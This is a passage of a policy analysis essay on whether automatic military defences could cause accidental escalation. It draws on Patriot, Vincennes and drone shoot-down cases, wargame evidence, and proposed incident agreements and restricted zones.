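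A stronger objection, specific to interceptors, is that two ships armed only with automatic missile defences cannot fight each other. Their interceptors have no targets until somebody attacks, and each successful interception leaves one fewer missile in the air. Altmann and Sauer worry about mobile autonomous weapons, not fixed defences of this kind.

The objection fails if the system also fires at launchers or shoots down aircraft or drones that were not attacking, because the adversary then has a new attack to respond to. The adversary's software could also mistake an interceptor launch for the start of an attack, but that can begin a spiral only if the adversary has weapons that attack automatically on such a warning. An interceptor limited to incoming munitions could therefore play a part in a flash war, but other weapons would have to keep the war going.

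### Nuclear forces

The gravest version of the speed argument concerns nuclear weapons, and Horowitz revised his view of it in 2026. He now thinks pessimists and optimists about military AI may both be right at different stages of a technology's life. At first, users trust the technology too much and are prone to automation bias. After some disappointments they may trust it too little, even though it has improved, and so ignore an algorithm that could have identified a false alarm. With experience, their trust comes to match its performance. Horowitz considers the first stage the most dangerous. His scheme is conceptual, and he notes that some technologies skip the cycle of hype and disappointment, so it cannot be used to predict how a particular weapon will affect a crisis.

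Horowitz gives most weight to whether a government is confident that enough of its nuclear weapons would survive a first strike for it to retaliate. A government with that confidence has little reason to automate its nuclear forces in risky ways, but one without it, such as North Korea or perhaps Pakistan, may be more tempted to do so. He also argues that a quick loss in a conventional war need not lead to nuclear use, because nuclear planners already expect that such a war might go badly. The risk grows, however, if conventional and nuclear forces share command systems. He considers the evidence too thin to support even a weak empirical claim about AI's effect on nuclear stability.

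AI could also recognise a missile launch sooner, giving leaders more time to check whether the warning is real. Horowitz and colleagues add that better information about an adversary's forces could reassure a government that no surprise attack is under way. They caution, however, that even if automation gives leaders more time when only one side has it, it may do harm when both sides use it to react at machine speed.

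Whether a frigate's gun fires by itself has little effect on the incentive to strike first, because shooting down a missile 5 km from a ship does not threaten another country's nuclear submarines. A national missile defence is different because it might stop the weapons that survive a first strike. Bermant argues that Golden Dome, the Trump administration's planned shield for the American homeland, leads Russia and China to fear this and to build up their offensive forces. Fetter and Wright find that Israel's experience with missile defence has little or no relevance to the missile threats facing the United States, since Israel was protecting a small area from medium-range missiles without countermeasures. Golden Dome could still alarm other nuclear powers if they expect it to work better than it does.

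Lonergan (2025), in *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence*, concludes that military AI will not affect deterrence uniformly. Deterrence requires both a credible threat and reassurance that an adversary who holds back will not be punished anyway. Speed and autonomy can strengthen the threat but weaken the reassurance, because the adversary may doubt that anyone can stop the punishment once it begins. In the calculation above, a credible threat of retaliation raises the expected harm from striking first, while weak reassurance raises the adversary's estimate of the chance that it will be attacked. Which effect is larger will depend on the weapon and the crisis. Horowitz's proposed Autonomous Incidents Agreement is partly meant to provide some of the missing reassurance.

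## Whether firing on the wrong target leads to war

An agreement on incidents would matter most after an automatic defence had destroyed something harmless. Air defences do sometimes hit the wrong aircraft. It is harder to tell whether governments go to war over such mistakes, because many of the best-documented victims were allies of the side that fired.

### How a harmless aircraft becomes a target

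Some errors start in a weapon's sensors or computers. Radar can confuse two aircraft flying close together, or pick up echoes from waves and weather. In the last days of the 1991 Gulf War, a Patriot battery failed to intercept a Scud missile that killed 28 American soldiers in their barracks. *Machine Failing*, a study of software in military accidents, explains that a timing error made Patriot's tracking less precise the longer the computer ran. Specialists had written a fix but gave it low priority because they did not expect crews to go so long without a restart. Armed forces can reduce failures to stop real missiles by letting a system fire more readily, but it will then hit more harmless aircraft.

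An air-defence battery can also misclassify what it detects. A jet descending quickly towards a radar can look much like a missile built to destroy radars. Military aircraft carry transponders that answer a coded "friend or foe" signal, but a transponder can break or a battery can fail to receive the reply. Airliners and neutral aircraft do not have the military codes, so a missing reply is weak evidence that an aircraft is hostile.

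Crews often fail to catch these mistakes. Horowitz cites experiments by the psychologists Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick, in which people did a monitoring task with or without a very reliable but imperfect automated aid. Those with the aid did worse. They missed events it did not flag, and followed its advice even when their training and fully reliable instruments contradicted it.

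An adversary can also cause an error on purpose, for example by flying a cheap drone along the path of an attacking missile. CNAS's *Autonomy and International Stability* (2024) notes that a state may provoke an uncrewed system to see how it has been programmed to react. The same tactic would work on a ship's defences.

### How often to expect an error

Even a very reliable system will make mistakes if it monitors enough traffic. Suppose the automatic defences in a busy region follow 10,000 harmless tracks a day, and the chance of firing on each is one in a million. They would fire on a harmless object once every 100 days on average. The chance of at least one such shot during a 30-day crisis would be about 26 per cent.

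Most of those shots would not hit a rival, and not every rival would retaliate. The table adds two more invented figures to show how much this matters.

| Illustration | Average time between events |
|---|---|
| Any wrong engagement | 100 days |
| Wrong engagement of a rival's craft, if these make up 5% of harmless tracks | 5.5 years |
| Armed response, if one in ten such engagements produces one | 55 years |
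| Armed response in a crisis, if the rival's craft make up 50% of tracks and it responds half the time | 400 days |

A crisis shortens the interval from decades to little more than a year, even though the weapon's accuracy does not change. The calculation also assumes that errors are independent, but a software fault could affect every ship that carries the same program.

Patriot's record in Iraq in 2003 was worse than one in a million. Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications* reports that the first 30 days of the war saw 41,000 aircraft sorties and nine ballistic missile attacks of the kind Patriot might have had to counter. Patriot shot down two friendly aircraft, or one for every 20,000 or so sorties. (The error rate per track was probably lower, since several batteries may track the same flight.)

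The crews' task was harder because real missiles were rare. Even if Patriot had recognised all nine attacks and mislabelled only one sortie in 10,000 as a missile, about four of its 13 missile warnings would have been false.

### The Patriot and *Vincennes* shoot-downs

Two days into the invasion of Iraq, a Patriot battery classified a British Tornado jet as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar. The American crew fired in self-defence on the computer's recommendation and killed both men aboard. The friend-or-foe system had failed. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew had a limited picture of the airspace. British investigators blamed several factors, including the way Patriot classified targets and the rules for firing.

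In the other case, Patriot misidentified a US Navy F/A-18 as a ballistic missile and recommended firing. Brookings cites a finding by the Center for Naval Analyses that the operator approved the recommendation without independently checking the available information. The pilot died. In both cases, people decided to fire based on faulty output from a machine, so neither was an autonomous defensive engagement. The political consequences were inquiries and changes in procedure, and Britain stayed in the coalition.

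The cruiser USS *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf on 3 July 1988, killing all 290 people aboard. The ship was fighting Iranian gunboats at the time, and its crew mistook the airliner for an Iranian F-14 fighter. According to the US Navy's investigation, the ship's Aegis system correctly recorded the airliner as climbing, but crew members told the captain that it was descending towards them, and he decided to fire.

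Whether Aegis would have spared the airliner if left to itself depends on the firing rule the crew had set. *Machine Failing* places part of the blame on decisions made long before the battle. Software developers who hear from sailors only at the end of a project tend to produce confusing displays that are by then too expensive to change.

Iran called the attack deliberate, complained to the UN Security Council and took the United States to the International Court of Justice. Washington expressed regret but maintained that the ship had acted in self-defence. In 1996 Washington agreed to pay $61.8 million to the victims' families without admitting liability. The shoot-down caused lasting anger in Iran, but the two countries did not go to war over it.

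More recent errors also involved human decisions. In December 2024 the cruiser USS *Gettysburg* shot down an American F/A-18 over the Red Sea, and both crew members ejected and survived. The ship's captain decided to fire. *Five minutes of chaos* (Seck, 2025) reports that a Navy investigation traced the error to a long pattern of rushed training and failed equipment.

On 4 December 2026 an American aircraft, rather than a ship or ground defence, shot down a US F-16 in the Middle East, and the pilot ejected. Phillips (2026), in *Air Force F-16 downed by US aircraft*, quotes the military's explanation of "incorrect targeting", which does not suggest that the other aircraft fired by itself. Abraham, in *Iran war*, counts four American fighters lost to apparent friendly fire in that war. Such losses show that identification remains difficult, but a loss should count as autonomous only if investigators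 find that nobody approved the shot.

### What governments do after a shoot-down

Friendly-fire cases are useful for studying how errors happen, but they are poor evidence about whether errors lead to escalation. Britain had no reason to think that the United States was attacking it, and could investigate the loss of the Tornado with American help. A rival fired on by mistake would have to consider that the first missile might be the start of an attack.

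The downing of Iran Air 655 is a better test, but Iran was the weaker side and had been at war with Iraq for almost eight years. It may have held back mainly because it was exhausted, so its restraint may not be typical of how governments treat mistakes.

Deliberate shoot-downs provide some of the missing evidence. During the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962, Soviet officers in Cuba shot down an American reconnaissance plane without Moscow's permission. This is perhaps the closest historical parallel to an automatic shot, because the Soviet government had not chosen to fire. President Kennedy did not retaliate, but said that the United States should destroy the missile sites if they fired on more planes. In 1969 North Korea shot down another American reconnaissance plane, killing 31 people. The United States mobilised forces but did not strike. After Turkey shot down a Russian jet in November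 2015, Russia bombed Turkish-backed rebels and supply convoys in Syria but did not attack Turkey.

None of these four incidents led to war between the countries involved. That is reassuring, but four cases are too few to rule out a substantial risk. If each incident had carried a one-in-five chance of war, there would still have been about a 41 per cent chance that none of them led to war.

An error can also escalate a conflict by misleading the side that makes it. In the second Gulf of Tonkin incident, in 1964, false radar returns helped persuade Americans that North Vietnamese torpedo boats were attacking their ships. The United States then entered the war directly. CNAS treats this as perhaps the best example of partly inadvertent escalation, though it notes that the US defence secretary appears to have misled Congress to win support for deeper involvement. An automatic defence that fired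 at a false echo could convince its own government that an attack had occurred.

CNAS finds that few major wars have begun through accidental encounters, but it expects the risk between the United States and China to be higher. The two sides would probably disagree about whose airspace or waters an incident happened in. China has often refused to use military hotlines, and both navies have strong reasons to fire their missiles first if they expect a battle. A mistake that Britain or even Iran could tolerate might therefore be more dangerous in the Taiwan Strait.

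### Losing a drone and losing a crew

The best experimental evidence on how the victim's side responds comes from *Wargame of Drones* (2022), by the political scientist Erik Lin-Greenberg. He randomly assigned 28 people with military experience to seven teams, each acting as a US military planning cell. The teams had 30 minutes to respond to a scenario in which a hostile state shot down an American reconnaissance aircraft over an ally's territory. In four teams' scenario the aircraft was a Predator drone, and in the other three teams' it was a crewed plane and four Americans died.

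All three teams that lost a crew recommended military strikes, but none of the four that lost a drone did. The drone teams proposed diplomatic protests, higher alert levels, fighter escorts and shows of force. They joked about the loss, and one player called the Predator "a mostly disposable asset". They still worried about looking weak, and one team threatened to use force if it lost another drone.

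With so few teams, the difference could be due to chance, but that is unlikely. If three teams were going to recommend strikes whatever they lost, random assignment would give exactly those three the crewed plane only one time in 35. In a survey of 158 US officers, respondents also preferred stronger responses to the loss of a crewed aircraft, even when the pilot was rescued, which suggests that deaths alone do not explain the difference.

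These games cannot show whether players would have forgiven a mistake, because the shoot-down was a hostile act. All the players were Americans with military experience, and no opposing team responded to their plans. But the results suggest that an automatic defence is much less likely to cause escalation by destroying a drone than by destroying a crewed aircraft. RAND's game fits this pattern, since it became much more dangerous once people died.

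Two Turkish shootdowns allow a rough real-world comparison. Turkey shot down a Russian drone a month before it destroyed the Russian jet, and Russia publicly ignored the loss of the drone.

On 20 June 2019 Iran shot down a US Navy Global Hawk, a surveillance drone worth about $130 million. President Trump approved strikes on Iranian targets but called them off shortly before they were due, saying that the expected deaths would be out of proportion to the loss of a drone. The United States carried out a cyberattack instead. The World (2022) concludes that the absence of a crew kept the incident from starting a broader war. That seems right, but the restraint also depended on Trump changing his mind.

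Fighting did follow the interception of a drone in February 2018. An Israeli helicopter shot down an Iranian drone that had entered Israeli airspace from Syria, and Israel then bombed the drone's control vehicle at a Syrian airbase. Syrian air defences shot down one of the attacking Israeli F-16s, injuring its crew, and Israel responded with a much larger wave of strikes on Syrian and Iranian targets.

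Israel escalated because it regarded the drone's flight as an attack, not because Iran wanted revenge for losing it. The largest strikes came after the loss of a crewed jet, as Lin-Greenberg's results would lead us to expect. People made all the decisions, but the episode shows what could happen if a defence fired at launch sites automatically. The first interception destroyed only a drone, while Israel's return strike put pilots within range of Syrian missiles.

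Drones may also lead to more confrontations. According to Boston University's *The Remote Revolution*, Lin-Greenberg argues that leaders take more risks when no crew is at risk, so conflicts become more frequent but usually less intense. UNIDIR (2023), the UN's disarmament research institute, also warns that armed drones may make it politically easier to use force. If so, automatic defences will have more drones to shoot at, and each drone shot down will carry a small risk that its owner retaliates, as Trump nearly did.

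### Whether "the machine did it" would calm a rival

A government whose system fires by mistake may find it hard to prove that nobody ordered the shot. Horowitz and Scharre (CNAS, 2021) point out that the other side may be unable to tell whether an autonomous system's action was an accident or a deliberate signal. The same problem exists with human crews, since governments do not always control their officers. Horowitz has since added that a software failure is especially difficult to show to be an accident.

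A government that had fired by mistake would blame the machine, but so might one that had fired on purpose and wanted to avoid retaliation. The rival therefore learns little from this excuse. It would learn more from actions that an attacker would be reluctant to take, such as pulling ships back, paying compensation quickly or opening the weapon's records to outside investigators. Armed forces would hesitate to share those records in a crisis, however, because the records would also show how the defence works.

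A rival that believed the government's explanation might still hold it responsible for switching on a weapon it did not properly control, and demand that the weapon stay off. Disbelief does not necessarily lead to war, since Iran rejected the American account of Flight 655 but responded by taking the United States to court.

### Supervision, restricted zones and rules

After the 2003 losses, the US Army tightened human control over Patriot. Brookings reports that crews must now use manual mode against aircraft, helicopters and cruise missiles, so that a person decides whether to fire. Crews may choose automatic mode against ballistic and anti-radiation missiles, and typically do.

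Crews usually let Patriot fire automatically at missiles, which leaves a serious gap because the system can mistake aircraft for missiles. It labelled the Tornado an anti-radiation missile and the F/A-18 a ballistic missile. If it made the same errors today, it could fire on both aircraft automatically. A supervisor can help only with enough time and a separate source of information, which the Tornado's battery lacked.

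Larry Lewis of the Center for Naval Analyses suggests that uncrewed vehicles could wait or move closer to identify a possible threat, because their owners can accept losing them. The commander of a ship with hundreds of sailors aboard cannot take the same risk.

Restricted zones reduce opportunities for error. If a zone kept nine-tenths of harmless traffic away from the defences in the earlier illustration, the average interval between wrong shots would rise from 100 days to 1,000. CNAS proposed in 2021 that states keep autonomous systems out of some areas, such as demilitarised zones and airspace near airline routes. Governments may resist such limits where the risk is greatest, because withdrawing from disputed waters can look like giving up a claim to them. If a zone warns other aircraft away, a pilot who strays into it by mistake will also look more hostile than if there were no zone.

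The proposed Autonomous Incidents Agreement would add rules of behaviour, advance notice of deployments and a hotline. It is modelled on the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement, which set rules for American and Soviet ships and aircraft operating near each other. Rivals could check compliance by watching whether a drone keeps its distance. CNAS also suggests a "shoot-second" rule, under which autonomous systems fire only after someone has fired on them. This would restrain patrol drones, but it would not have saved the Tornado, because the Patriot system had mistaken it for an incoming missile.

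Horowitz expects such an agreement to work best in peacetime, and thinks the 1972 agreement only mildly reduced the risk of accidental conflict. CNAS's 2024 report recommends limiting new rules to things the other side can verify, such as a craft's position, markings and radio broadcasts. A rival facing an automatic defence would most want to know whether a craft is operating autonomously and when its programming allows it to fire, but the report describes both as hard to verify.

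Gaps in existing rules would be easier to fill. In March 2023 a Russian fighter dumped fuel on an American drone over the Black Sea and then collided with it, destroying it. In *Uncrewed but Confident* (2024), Thomas Shugart, a retired US Navy submarine officer, observes that the pilot's conduct would have broken the 1972 US-Soviet Incidents at Sea Agreement if the drone had carried a crew. He wants the United States and China to extend their own safety agreements to uncrewed craft.

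CNAS and the Hoover Institution tested such rules in a tabletop exercise set about six years in the future. Breaking Defense's *Avoiding accidental armageddon* describes the scenario, in which the United States sends a carrier group to support the Philippines in the South China Sea, and both it and China deploy large numbers of uncrewed craft. The expert players concluded that the United States and its allies should adopt safety rules even if China rejected them, or agreed to them and then broke them. Shugart argues that the United States would give up little by following the rules, since it would probably program its craft to behave that way anyway, and that predictable behaviour by even one side removes some of the confusion.

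Experts reached that conclusion by judgement, not by measuring a reduction in accidents. Shugart also reports that scenario exercises suggest the rules may not work in a full-blown crisis, when each side might use uncrewed craft because it can risk losing them. The rules mostly cover how drones and uncrewed vessels move and communicate, not when a warship's missile defences may fire.

Shugart proposes a way for each side to announce that an uncrewed craft has "gone rogue" and is no longer under its control. A navy could send a similar message within minutes if its defences fired on the wrong target. The rival would have more reason to believe it if no second missile followed.
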